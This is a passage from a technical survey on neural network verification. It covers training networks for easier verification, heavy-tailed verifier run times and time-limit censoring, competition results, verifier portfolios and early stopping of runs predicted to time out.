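The stability loss raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points on the two-layer network and by 55 on the six-layer one, without reducing test accuracy. Most neurons in the convolutional network were already stable, and the best variant that kept its accuracy added only about one point. In the best combination of network and verifier, stabilising neurons raised the number of solved queries by a factor of 5.92, again without reducing accuracy. MN-BaB had already solved all 50 queries on the fully connected networks, so it could only become faster. On the two-layer network, its speed increased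 by a factor of 14, or by more than 30 with an accuracy loss of about one percentage point.

No variant was best in every case. The stability loss usually preserved accuracy well, but the best estimate to use with it depended on the network and the verifier. More precise estimates were not always worthwhile. With tuned linear bounds, the stability loss made training more than five times as long.

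The gain in solved queries may come partly from changed margins. The study counts both safe and unsafe answers as solved. To obtain hard queries, Xu and colleagues chose radii at which roughly equal numbers of answers were safe and unsafe, then used the same radii for every variant of an architecture. If stabilising neurons also shifted the radius at which each answer changes from safe to unsafe, some queries became easier because they were no longer close to that threshold.

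### Neuron behaviour consistency

The method of Liu and colleagues, whose run times at different radii appeared earlier, needs no bounds during training. For each image, a gradient search looks for a perturbed copy on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from the original, and training penalises the difference. In each hidden layer, the loss uses the cosine similarity between the two lists of pre-activations, because counting the neurons that change phase would give no useful gradient. The similarity is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. For the output layer, the loss penalises differences in the predicted probabilities. Because the search tries only some inputs, a neuron can look consistent during training and still be unstable.

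Liu and colleagues trained their digit classifiers at ε = 0.3. At that radius, α,β-CROWN proved 60.1% and 47.4% of the images safe on the two small networks trained with their method. The best of the three competing methods reached 35.5% and 13.3%, and the ReLU stability loss reached 7.0% and 3.9%. However, Xiao and colleagues had used the stability loss to train a network that appears to have the same architecture as the second small network, and had proved 80.7% of images safe at the same radius and time limit. They also used ℓ1 regularisation and pruning, so Liu and colleagues' comparison probably understates what the stability loss can achieve as part of a full training recipe.

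α,β-CROWN proved none of the images safe on the large consistency-trained network at ε = 0.3, even though an attack failed on 91.9% of them. Liu and colleagues also combined their loss with each of the other methods, which gives four versions of this network with similar shares of stable neurons.

| Training of the large network | Stable neurons | Accuracy under attack | Proved safe at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
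| Consistency alone | 52.5% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| Consistency and TRADES | 51.8% | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| Consistency and PGD training | 57.4% | 92.3% | 4.4% |
| Consistency and ReLU stability loss | 53.8% | 91.2% | 38.9% |

The first and last networks differ by little more than one point in stable neurons and less than one point in accuracy under attack, but the verifier proved nothing on one and 38.9% on the other. The number of unstable neurons can't explain this difference. A likely explanation is that the stability loss uses interval bounds, so it also narrowed the ranges of neurons that remained unstable. The paper reports neither those ranges nor the margins, so this is a guess.

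Combining methods lowered the large network's clean accuracy by at most 0.5 points. On the small networks with PGD training, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 and 5.7 points, and the share of images proved safe at ε = 0.1 by 7.6 and 11.2 points.

### Modifying neurons and weights

Other methods change the network's structure or edit its weights after training. Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions. A grafted neuron has no phase to determine and no relaxation error, but the network no longer computes the same function or has a standard ReLU architecture. Xu and colleagues point out that the method needed a customised verifier to show a performance gain.

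Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) instead use mixed-integer programming to make a trained network's weights sparser. Liu and colleagues caution that this takes a lot of computation and may not scale to large networks. They also argue that the original network limits what any later editing can achieve. Removing the smallest weights is much simpler, and it made verification much faster for the SDP-trained digit classifier described earlier.

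### The cost in accuracy

Certified training barely lowers clean accuracy on easy tasks. For digits at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 99.2% with MTL-IBP, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and proved 98.4% of the test images safe. On colour photographs, certified training lowers clean accuracy much more. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best settings of each method and verified the resulting networks with α,β-CROWN. The table gives some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and proved safe.

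| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| | IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

In Mao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training of the same type of network reached 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on Tiny ImageNet. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, newer certified training methods lose much less clean accuracy than earlier ones did. At the larger radius, 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved since the first interval-based methods, and newer methods gain only a few points of clean accuracy.

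All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they used separate validation images instead on CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

The benefits also depend on the training radius. Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing often raises certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues, for example, used a training radius of 0.2 for digit classifiers intended for ε = 0.1. However, the training loss does nothing to keep the bounds tight above the training radius. Liu and colleagues criticise the ReLU stability loss for this dependence, although their own loss uses perturbed copies of inputs within a chosen radius.

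### Whether easy networks are merely over-regularised

Training for easy verification could push a network part of the way towards giving every input the same scores. A network that did this completely would be trivial to verify but useless as a classifier.

In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 8/255, adding the stability loss cut the average number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved safe from 7.1% to 20.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. Without the stability loss, the network was robust on between 7.1% and 31.3% of the images, where the lower figure is the share proved safe and the upper is the share on which the attack failed. With the loss, the range was 20.3% to 22.7%. The network may therefore have become less robust even though the verifier could prove more images safe.

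There is good evidence that such strong regularisation isn't always necessary. Mao and colleagues measure it by propagation tightness, the width of a near-exact range divided by the width that intervals give. A value near 1 means that training has constrained the weights until intervals are almost exact. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. With a capable solver, it is therefore better to constrain the weights less and let the search remove the remaining error. At large radii, the relationship between tightness and certified accuracy was no longer clear, and reducing the regularisation could lower accuracy.

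Inactive neurons are not a reliable sign of lost capacity either. On digits at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than plain interval training but achieved higher clean and certified accuracy. The regularisation can also make a network more robust, not just easier to verify. At ε = 0.3, the best certified digit classifier resisted attack on 94.7% of the images, compared with 93.8% for one trained with PGD.

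The objection is strongest for photographs at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained network in Mao and colleagues' comparison had a clean accuracy of 79.0% and resisted attack on 42.5% of the images, but the verifier tried ten images and could not prove any of them safe. The best certifiably trained network had a clean accuracy of 52.7% and resisted attack on 36.1% of the images, and the verifier proved 35.3% of the images safe.

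## Why a few queries take most of the time

Run times usually vary widely across verification queries. The first relaxed bound or a quick attack settles many queries almost immediately, fewer need a search that finishes within minutes, and the rest are still running at the time limit. Tjeng and colleagues report the average and several percentiles of the number of search nodes for their eleven networks. A 99th percentile of 540, for example, means that 99% of the images needed at most 540 nodes.

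| Network and training | ε | Mean | Median | 95th | 99th | 99.9th | Maximum | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 698 | 1,387 | 0% |
| | 0.2 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 540 | 2,151 | 7,105 | 0% |
| | 0.3 | 32 | 0 | 119 | 788 | 2,123 | 19,650 | 0% |
| | 0.4 | 57 | 1 | 320 | 932 | 3,455 | 43,274 | 0% |
| Digits, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 87 | 0 | 3 | 2,129 | 11,625 | 103,481 | 0% |
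| Digits, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2,385 | 20,784 | 0.01% |
| | 0.3 | 306 | 0 | 1,557 | 4,319 | 28,064 | 185,500 | 0.07% |
| Digits, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 750 | 0 | 3,529 | 20,195 | 31,559 | 50,360 | 3.0% |
| Digits, one hidden layer, certified (SDP) | 0.1 | 4,641 | 39 | 21,689 | 27,120 | 29,770 | 29,887 | 16.5% |
| Photographs, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 196 | 0 | 1 | 4,166 | 29,774 | 51,010 | 0.36% |
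| Photographs, residual, certified | 8/255 | 41 | 0 | 3 | 1,339 | 4,239 | 5,022 | 0.31% |

On ten of the eleven networks, the median image needed at most one node. On the digit classifier with two hidden layers, the hardest 5% of the 10,000 test images accounted for at least 98% of all nodes, and a single image accounted for 12%. On the large convolutional network at ε = 0.1, one image accounted for a quarter of the nodes for that network.

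A few queries can account for a smaller share of the time than of the nodes, because the solver computes bounds for every image. On the small certified network at ε = 0.1, for example, the few long searches barely affect the total time. But on the SDP-trained network, timeouts alone make up about 63% of the total time.

Solving times can be distributed differently for other tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested general software verifiers with a 900-second limit and found that correct answers were spread more evenly over that period.

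### Each further level can double the search

The rough model from the section on unstable neurons explains much of this pattern. In that model, a query with shortfall D needs about 2^(D/δ) leaves if each split gains δ. If δ = 0.1 and the solver handles 1,000 leaves per second, a shortfall of 1.0 needs 10 levels of splits and takes about one second. A shortfall of 1.5 takes about 33 seconds, and one of 2.5 takes more than nine hours.

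Under this model, few queries should also finish between one second and 600 seconds. Each level of splitting doubles the search time, so a 600-second search is only about nine levels deeper than a one-second search (2⁹ = 512). If some queries in a set need no splits and others need 50 levels, few will fall within those nine. Raising the time limit tenfold allows just over three more levels.

*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* reports search depths for four ACAS Xu properties. With an older rule for choosing splits, depth averaged 0.9, 5.0 and 7.2 levels on three of the properties, and every query on those three finished. On the fourth, it averaged 17.9 levels, and 4 of 34 queries reached the three-hour limit. A full tree has 128 leaves at seven levels and about 262,000 at eighteen. The 17.9 average excludes unfinished trees, so the true figure is probably higher.

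### What a heavy tail is

Let T be the run time of a randomly chosen query. Its distribution has a heavy tail if, for large t,

P(T > t) ≈ C·t^(−α),  with 0 < α < 2,

where C is a positive constant. If α is 1, doubling t halves the share of queries still running. An exponential tail shrinks much faster, because each additional second removes a fixed fraction of the remaining queries.

When α is at most 1, the mean is infinite. With α = 1, half as many queries take 200 to 400 seconds as take 100 to 200, but each takes about twice as long, so both groups add the same total time. Each later doubling of the time range adds that amount again, so the sum grows without limit. When α is above 1 but at most 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so averages from different samples can differ widely even when the samples are large.

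Search trees can produce such a tail. Suppose each level doubles the number of nodes, and a fraction q of the queries that reach any depth need another level. The number of nodes then has a power-law tail with α = log₂(1/q), so α is 1 if half the queries need another level each time and about 0.5 if 70% do.

A complete verifier's mean run time on a finite set of queries must be finite, because its search tree has at most 2^U leaves. A power law can therefore describe its run times only over a limited range.

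### The original findings on satisfiability

Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, believed they were the first to find heavy-tailed distributions in a purely computational setting. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) extended the work to several solvers and kinds of problem in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Their solvers build up a solution one choice at a time and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. They randomised each solver by letting it choose at random among options that its own rule scored as equal or nearly equal, and the solver still could not miss a solution.

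They then ran it 10,000 times on a single problem, changing only the random seed. The task was to complete a partly filled 11-by-11 grid so that no symbol repeats in a row or column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. The average number of backtracks kept jumping as they added runs, while the median quickly settled at 1. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

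Some problems that had seemed exceptionally hard were easy with another seed. Gomes and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came from the combination of the problem and the details of the algorithm. This suggested stopping a run early and restarting it with a new seed. Restarts removed the heavy tail and made some solvers up to a hundred times faster. But Gomes, Fernàndez Camon and colleagues (2005) stress that heavy tails do not occur on every problem.

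### Different queries and different seeds

These experiments separate differences in run time between queries from differences caused by a solver's random choices on the same query. Restarts help only with the second kind, because if every run on a query needs a huge tree, starting again wastes time.

Published run-time distributions for neural network verifiers appear to show only how run time varies across queries, usually with one run of each. Verifiers make some random choices, such as the starting points of attacks, so run time could also depend on the seed. Li and Nguyen ran each ReluSplitter query five times, but they used the median and did not study the spread. Without many runs per query, we can't tell whether a timeout reflects a hard query or an unlucky run.

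No one appears to have formally fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to verifier run times. People who call these run times heavy-tailed usually just mean that a few queries take very long. A basic test is to plot P(T > t), the probability that a run time T exceeds t, against t on log-log axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential tail curves downwards increasingly steeply.

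The percentiles in the first table allow a crude version of this test for the five networks without timeouts. The implied α ranges from 0.4 to 2.3 between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and from 0.9 to 3.4 between the 99.9th percentile and the maximum. From the first interval to the second, it rises on some networks and falls on others. No single power law fits all five networks, but only about ten images per network lie above the 99.9th percentile, far too few to settle the question.

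### What time limits hide

When a query reaches the time limit, its run time is censored, meaning we know only that the true run time is longer than the limit. Suppose that 95 of 100 queries take one second each and the other five stop at a limit of 600 seconds. The table compares the recorded figures with the true ones if those five would need 100,000 seconds each.

| Measure | Recorded (s) | True (s) |
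|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 31 | 5,001 |
| Geometric mean | 1.4 | 1.8 |

How long the five hard queries take doesn't affect the median, while the recorded mean depends mostly on the chosen time limit. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so extreme values affect it less. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports the geometric mean and the share of timeouts separately for easy, medium and hard queries.

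Averaging only the solved queries can make a better solver look worse. In the example, this average is one second. If another solver takes the same time on those 95 queries and also solves three of the hard ones in 400 seconds each, its average is 13 seconds. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) rejects average time as a measure for this reason.

A penalised average instead counts each timeout as a fixed multiple of the limit. PAR-2, common in satisfiability competitions, uses twice the limit, and PAR-10 uses ten times. In the example, PAR-2 is 61 seconds and PAR-10 is 301. Both scores improve when a solver finishes more queries, but the penalty is a convention and doesn't estimate the missing run times. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) recorded every timeout as one hour, even for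 three solvers that had stopped after five minutes, so the penalty multiple differed between solvers.

Censoring affects node counts too. On the SDP-trained network in the first table, 16.5% of images timed out, so the maximum and 95th percentile mainly show how many nodes the solver can process in 20 minutes. The maximum is only 1.4 times the 95th percentile, but because of the timeouts this is not good evidence of a short tail.

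### Reading a cactus plot

A cactus plot shows the full range of run times instead of one summary number. For each solver, the solved queries are sorted from fastest to slowest. The horizontal axis shows the number solved, and the vertical axis, often logarithmic, shows the time limit needed to solve that many. A long flat stretch near the bottom represents easy queries, and a steep rise means that extra time solves few more. The curve ends at the total number solved. A better solver's curve lies lower and extends further to the right. Bunel and colleagues swap the axes and plot the share of queries solved against the time allowed, so a higher curve is better.

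A longer time limit extends such a curve without changing the part already drawn. The hundredth point on two curves may represent different queries, because the queries are sorted separately for each solver. The plot also doesn't show why a solver failed on the missing queries. For the software verifiers mentioned earlier, more than half of the inconclusive runs were timeouts, but almost a third ended within seconds, often because the tool could not handle the query.

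### Unsolved queries in the competitions

The competition reports have the same limitation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and the report by Ladner and colleagues a year later give the share of queries each solver answered correctly. The remainder includes timeouts, crashes, wrong answers and "unknown" results, so it is only an upper limit on the share of timeouts.

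| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN unsolved, 2025 / 2026 | NeuralSAT unsolved, 2025 / 2026 | PyRAT unsolved, 2025 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.6% | 0.5% / 0% |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 0% / 0% | 0.9% / 10.8% | 9.4% / 3.1% |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 0% / 0% | 38.1% / 37.6% | 79.4% / 16.0% |
| CORA (images, short limits) | 15.0% / 15.6% | 15.6% / 16.1% | 17.8% / 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 35.5% / 20.0% | 44.0% / 31.5% | 57.0% / 40.5% |

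Of the 117 queries that NeuralSAT left unsolved on SafeNLP in 2026, 86 had a wrong answer or lacked a valid counterexample, so counting all unsolved queries as timeouts would be misleading. PyRAT's large improvement on nn4sys may be partly due to hardware, since it ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026.

The rules also affect these figures. They cap the sum of a benchmark's query time limits at six hours, so benchmarks with more queries need shorter limits. SafeNLP allows 20 seconds for each of its 1,080 queries, while ACAS Xu allows 116 seconds for each of its 186.

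### How the choice of queries shapes the tail

In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN left 209 of 3,373 queries unsolved. Of these, 190 came from five image benchmarks that contain a quarter of all the queries. Designers deliberately selected difficult queries for four of these benchmarks, and the fifth, CORA, uses short time limits to encourage fast verification.

For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the designers removed images that a basic linear bound could prove safe. For a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers that also contain operations other than ReLUs), they removed both these images and those on which a strong attack succeeded. Such filters leave only queries of medium or high difficulty. If 800 of 1,000 queries are trivial and 20 time out, removing the trivial ones raises the timeout rate from 2% to 10%, although no query has become harder.

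The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows the effect of selection most clearly. Its designers trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out, using about 35 days of computing time. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% on the two CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 to 14.3% on the wider of the two networks with ε = 2/255.

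The designers then drew ten queries from each network: two that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Known timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, six times their share in the full set. α,β-CROWN left 37% of the benchmark unsolved in the competition. That figure is useful for comparing solvers, but it greatly overstates how often verification fails on these networks. The selection also relied on one solver's running times, and another solver may time out on different queries.

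Unfiltered queries from an application can include a much smaller share of very slow queries. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to check whether small parts of a network reproduce its behaviour throughout an input region. With a limit of only 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, 1% of queries timed out on digits and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on traffic signs and 5% on a network for taxiing aircraft.

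An overall rate can also hide large differences within a benchmark. The verifier in *FocusBranch* solved 87.8% of its 3,189 queries, but adding more of the easy three-pixel queries would raise that rate without improving the verifier. Li and Nguyen's selection of quickly solved queries had the opposite effect to the competition filters, because it removed the slowest of the original queries before the experiment began.

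## Why verifiers succeed on different queries, and how run time is predicted

As the two-neuron example showed, how hard a query is depends on the solver. On the 14 queries built from mutually exclusive neuron pairs, PyRAT needed an average of 21 seconds, while NeuralSAT failed to prove eight of them within 600 seconds. Users can solve more queries by combining verifiers that fail on different ones.

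### Measuring how verifiers complement each other

The virtual best solver is an imaginary solver that matches the fastest real solver on every query. It shows what a perfect choice of solver would achieve. The example below has three solvers, three queries and a time limit of 100 seconds.

| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Virtual best solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 10 s | 50 s | timeout | 10 s |
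| Query 2 | 80 s | 20 s | timeout | 20 s |
| Query 3 | timeout | timeout | 5 s | 5 s |
| Queries solved | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

Let s(V) be the number of queries that at least one solver in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of a solver v is

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

the number of queries that only v solves. Solver C solves the fewest queries but is the only one with a positive marginal contribution. A and B both score zero because each can replace the other, although a good portfolio needs one of them.

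The Shapley value corrects for this. It adds the solvers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the number of newly solved queries each solver contributes. A contributes two queries if it joins before B and none if it joins after, so its average is one. More generally, a query that k solvers can solve adds 1/k to the Shapley value of each. The Shapley values therefore add up to the number of queries that at least one solver solves.

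A real portfolio can match the virtual best solver's times only if it picks the fastest solver for each query in advance. If A, B and C instead share one processor equally, the three queries take 30, 60 and 15 seconds, three times as long as with the virtual best solver. A fair test therefore gives the whole portfolio the same computing budget as a single solver.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

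König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, applied these measures to 41 digit classifiers and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They checked robustness around 100 images per network at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, for a total of 71,100 queries. Five verifiers ran on a single CPU core with 3 GB of memory, and three ran on a GPU. Each run was limited to one hour, and all verifiers used their default settings. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

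The table covers the ReLU networks without max pooling at a radius of 0.012, with 2,500 queries per row. It also draws on König's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, which includes the study.

| Verifiers and dataset | Best single verifier | Solved by the best | Solved by at least one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, digits | VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,913 | 6.3% |
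| CPU, CIFAR-10 | Neurify | 915 | 972 | 6.2% |
| GPU, digits | β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 | 2.7% |
| GPU, CIFAR-10 | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 | 1.4% |

No verifier was best throughout, but an ideal portfolio would have solved only a few per cent more queries than the best single verifier in each row. Running two verifiers for half an hour each achieved part of this gain. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 of the CIFAR-10 queries, close to the ideal portfolio's 972. On the digit queries, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817, only 18 more than VeriNet alone solved in an hour.

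Verifiers can rank very differently by number of solved queries than by marginal contribution. β-CROWN solved the most digit queries of the GPU verifiers, but its marginal contribution was zero because each query it solved was also solved by at least one of the other two.

Which verifier does best also depends on the radius. On digits, Marabou solved far fewer queries than most other CPU verifiers at small radii but was competitive or better at large ones. Over all nine radii, it solved 9,457 digit queries, compared with VeriNet's 15,800, but its total included 784 that no other CPU verifier solved. The published Shapley values add up to about 17,320 queries, so the ideal CPU portfolio would have solved 9.6% more than VeriNet.

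Some of these differences come from which networks and input formats each verifier supports, not from search. Every CPU verifier returned errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries, often because it couldn't process the network's structure. Neurify timed out on only 70. On digits, it failed on 1,000 queries, mostly because it requires a different image format. A verifier can therefore have a high marginal contribution just because it supports a network that the others don't. Of the 972 CIFAR-10 queries that the CPU verifiers solved, 946 were unsafe, so the CIFAR-10 results mainly reflect how well verifiers find counterexamples.

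König also analysed the 2022 competition, where developers could tune their tools to the benchmarks. The GPU verifiers complemented each other much less there, and only β-CROWN had a positive marginal contribution among them. On convolutional and residual networks, there was more complementarity once the CPU verifiers were included. Marabou solved only 122 of those queries, but 36 of them were solved by no other verifier. β-CROWN solved 312, including 15 that no other verifier solved. König attributes the difference between the competition and the larger study mainly to the competition's smaller set of networks, 17 instead of 79. Tuning may also have contributed, since a well-tuned verifier has fewer weaknesses for others to cover.

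### How bounding and splitting shape the results

Verifiers differ more on the queries that Troxell and colleagues constructed. The table gives the number of correct answers on the plain ReLU families where the verifiers' scores differed, and on two competition benchmarks.

| Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive pairs (14) | 13 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
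| Exact radius (31) | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Sums of ReLUs as rival scores (22) | 19 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 0 |
| Paired biases, convolutional (46) | 36 | 35 | 34 | 36 | 31 |
| MNIST FC (90) | 41 | 35 | 38 | 47 | 37 |
| Oval21 (30) | 15 | 18 | 20 | 8 | 3 |

The two zeros for nnenum occurred because it didn't support the networks, not because its search failed. All verifiers ran on a server with 32 CPU cores and no GPU, which puts α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at a disadvantage because both normally use a GPU. Troxell and colleagues don't explain how the solvers' methods led to the scores, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

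On the mutually exclusive pairs, a solver does well if its bounds preserve the link between the two neurons of a pair. PyRAT can do this with zonotopes, which are sets that describe each neuron as a linear function of shared variables. α,β-CROWN can do it with linear bound propagation. Such solvers may need few splits, as in the two-pair example.

A solver that splits the paired neurons themselves may face many more combinations. If the unproved queries all ran to the time limit, NeuralSAT averaged about 390 seconds on the six queries it proved, compared with 29 seconds for α,β-CROWN on its 13, which would fit a long search through phases. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also still uses a simplex-based search at its core, which may explain its low score.

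The exact-radius queries leave almost no room for relaxation error, so they require a deep search. NeuralSAT's conflict clauses may help it with that search. nnenum carries sets of possible values through the layers and can split them until they are exact, which is feasible on networks with at most 200 ReLUs. Arithmetic precision also affected the scores, because some of the misses were the false counterexamples described earlier.

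Oval21 contains larger convolutional networks. Its designers choose radii at which both attacks and incomplete verifiers fail, so most queries need a search (Kaulen, König and Hoos, *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, 2025). Without a GPU, α,β-CROWN can explore far fewer subproblems in the same time, whereas Marabou was designed to run on CPUs. PyRAT and nnenum may have struggled because the sets they track become loose or slow to compute on large image networks. These scores also count unsafe answers, so Marabou's lead may come partly from finding counterexamples.

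Even choosing one verifier per family would give more correct answers than using the same verifier for every query. Over all 345 queries, including the families left out of the table, the best single verifier, α,β-CROWN, gave 249 correct answers. Using the highest scorer in each family would have given 269, or 8% more. This estimate is optimistic because it relies on knowing the results in advance. Choosing separately for each query could do better still, since two verifiers with equal scores may have solved different queries.

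### Features, a model and a decision

Algorithm selection tries to predict which solver will be fastest on a new query. A program first computes features, which are numbers that describe the query and take little time to obtain. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs then uses these features to predict each solver's run time or probability of finishing, and the program starts the most promising solver. With a single solver, the program can use the same prediction to decide whether to continue a run or stop it.

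These methods are common in the verification of ordinary software. *CHCVerif* (2025) reports that about a third of the entries in that field's 2025 competition used algorithm selection or a portfolio. For neural networks, *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) studies algorithm selection for verifiers based on mixed-integer programming.

Kaulen and colleagues instead predict whether a run will reach its time limit, and believe they were the first to apply run-time prediction to neural network verification. Some of their features stay fixed during the run:

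- the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image;
- the verifier's first bounds on the margin, and any improved bounds it computes before splitting;
- the margin at the best input found by an attack;
- the number of unstable neurons;
- for VeriNet, the share of output constraints already proved safe.

Other features track the progress of the search. They include the number of subproblems created and bounded, the fraction already verified, the current bounds on the margin, the depth of the tree, and the time taken by the last batch of subproblems.

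Every 10 seconds, the method updates these features and passes them to a random forest, a set of 200 decision trees that vote on whether the query will be solved before the 600-second limit. Each checkpoint has its own forest, because 1,000 open subproblems mean something different after 10 seconds than after 500. If the forest's confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold θ, the method stops the run and returns "unknown". A wrong prediction can therefore stop a run that would have solved the query, but it can't produce a false answer.

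### Time saved and queries lost

Kaulen and colleagues tested three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to eleven benchmarks of 500 to 980 queries each. They ran every query to completion or timeout, then simulated the stopping rule on the recorded data. For each benchmark and verifier, they trained on four-fifths of the queries and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested every query.

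With θ = 0.99, the method recognised 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable queries still running after 10 seconds. It cut run time by 64%, averaged over benchmarks and verifiers. Total GPU time fell by 77%, from about 1,072 hours to 242. This reduction is larger because the method saved the most time on the benchmarks with the most timeouts.

| Verifier | Queries solved without stopping | Queries lost | GPU hours without stopping | GPU hours with stopping |
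|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 5,785 | 17 | 326 | 71 |
| VeriNet | 4,558 | 18 | 434 | 132 |
| Oval | 3,005 | 6 | 313 | 39 |

The method lost only 0.3% of the solved queries, but many of the solved queries finish within the first 10 seconds and are never at risk of being lost. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark named after Marabou, VeriNet lost eight queries, about half of those it would have solved after the first checkpoint. For this benchmark, the forests had few slow but successful runs to learn from.

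A shorter time limit would also save time, but it would stop every slow query, including solvable ones. On the same benchmark, a 10-second limit would have saved almost all the time spent on timeouts, but it would have lost the 11 to 15 queries that the verifiers solved after that point. With the stopping rule, α,β-CROWN lost only one and used 5% of the original time.

Lowering θ stops runs sooner, but the verifier solves fewer queries. The table shows this for CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN solves 361 queries and VeriNet solves 279 when no runs are stopped early.

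| Threshold θ | α,β-CROWN hours | α,β-CROWN queries lost | VeriNet hours | VeriNet queries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no stopping | 24.7 | 0 | 40.3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 1 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 5 | 6.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 18 | 1.8 | 46 |

Predicting the run time itself was much harder. Predictions made 10 seconds into α,β-CROWN's run had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true times on one fully connected digit network, but −0.37 on a convolutional one where almost every query had finished by then. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that these predictions don't generalise well enough to be useful.

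### Which features mattered

Kaulen and colleagues measured each feature's importance by its Shapley value, which estimates how much the feature contributes to a prediction, and by retraining the predictor without it. Features describing the state of the search tree mattered most. For α,β-CROWN, the most important were the number of subproblems created, the number visited and the current lower bound. VeriNet's predictions relied most on the number of bounded subproblems and the share verified, while Oval's also relied heavily on tree depth and batch times.

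The initial bounds and the attack's result were useful for predicting run time mainly at early checkpoints. They mattered more on two fully connected digit networks, because α,β-CROWN spends the first 240 seconds on these networks tightening bounds by mixed-integer programming, which leaves little of the search tree to observe.

The number of unstable neurons was of minor importance for α,β-CROWN and had little effect for VeriNet. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this is because the number limits the maximum depth of the search tree, and no search came close to exploring the full tree in 600 seconds. The test design may also have reduced the number's importance, because each benchmark uses a single network, often at a single radius, so the number probably varies less than it does between networks. The first lower bound also already reflects the errors that unstable neurons cause. The low ranking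 is therefore compatible with the earlier evidence that unstable counts help explain differences between networks.

### Limits of prediction and selection

All eleven benchmarks concern the robustness of image classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues trained and tested their prediction models within each benchmark, so the results don't show whether a model trained on one network works on another. Some features seem unlikely to transfer directly. For example, a lower bound of −2 may be close to zero for a network with large output scores but not for one with small scores, and batch times depend on the network and the hardware.

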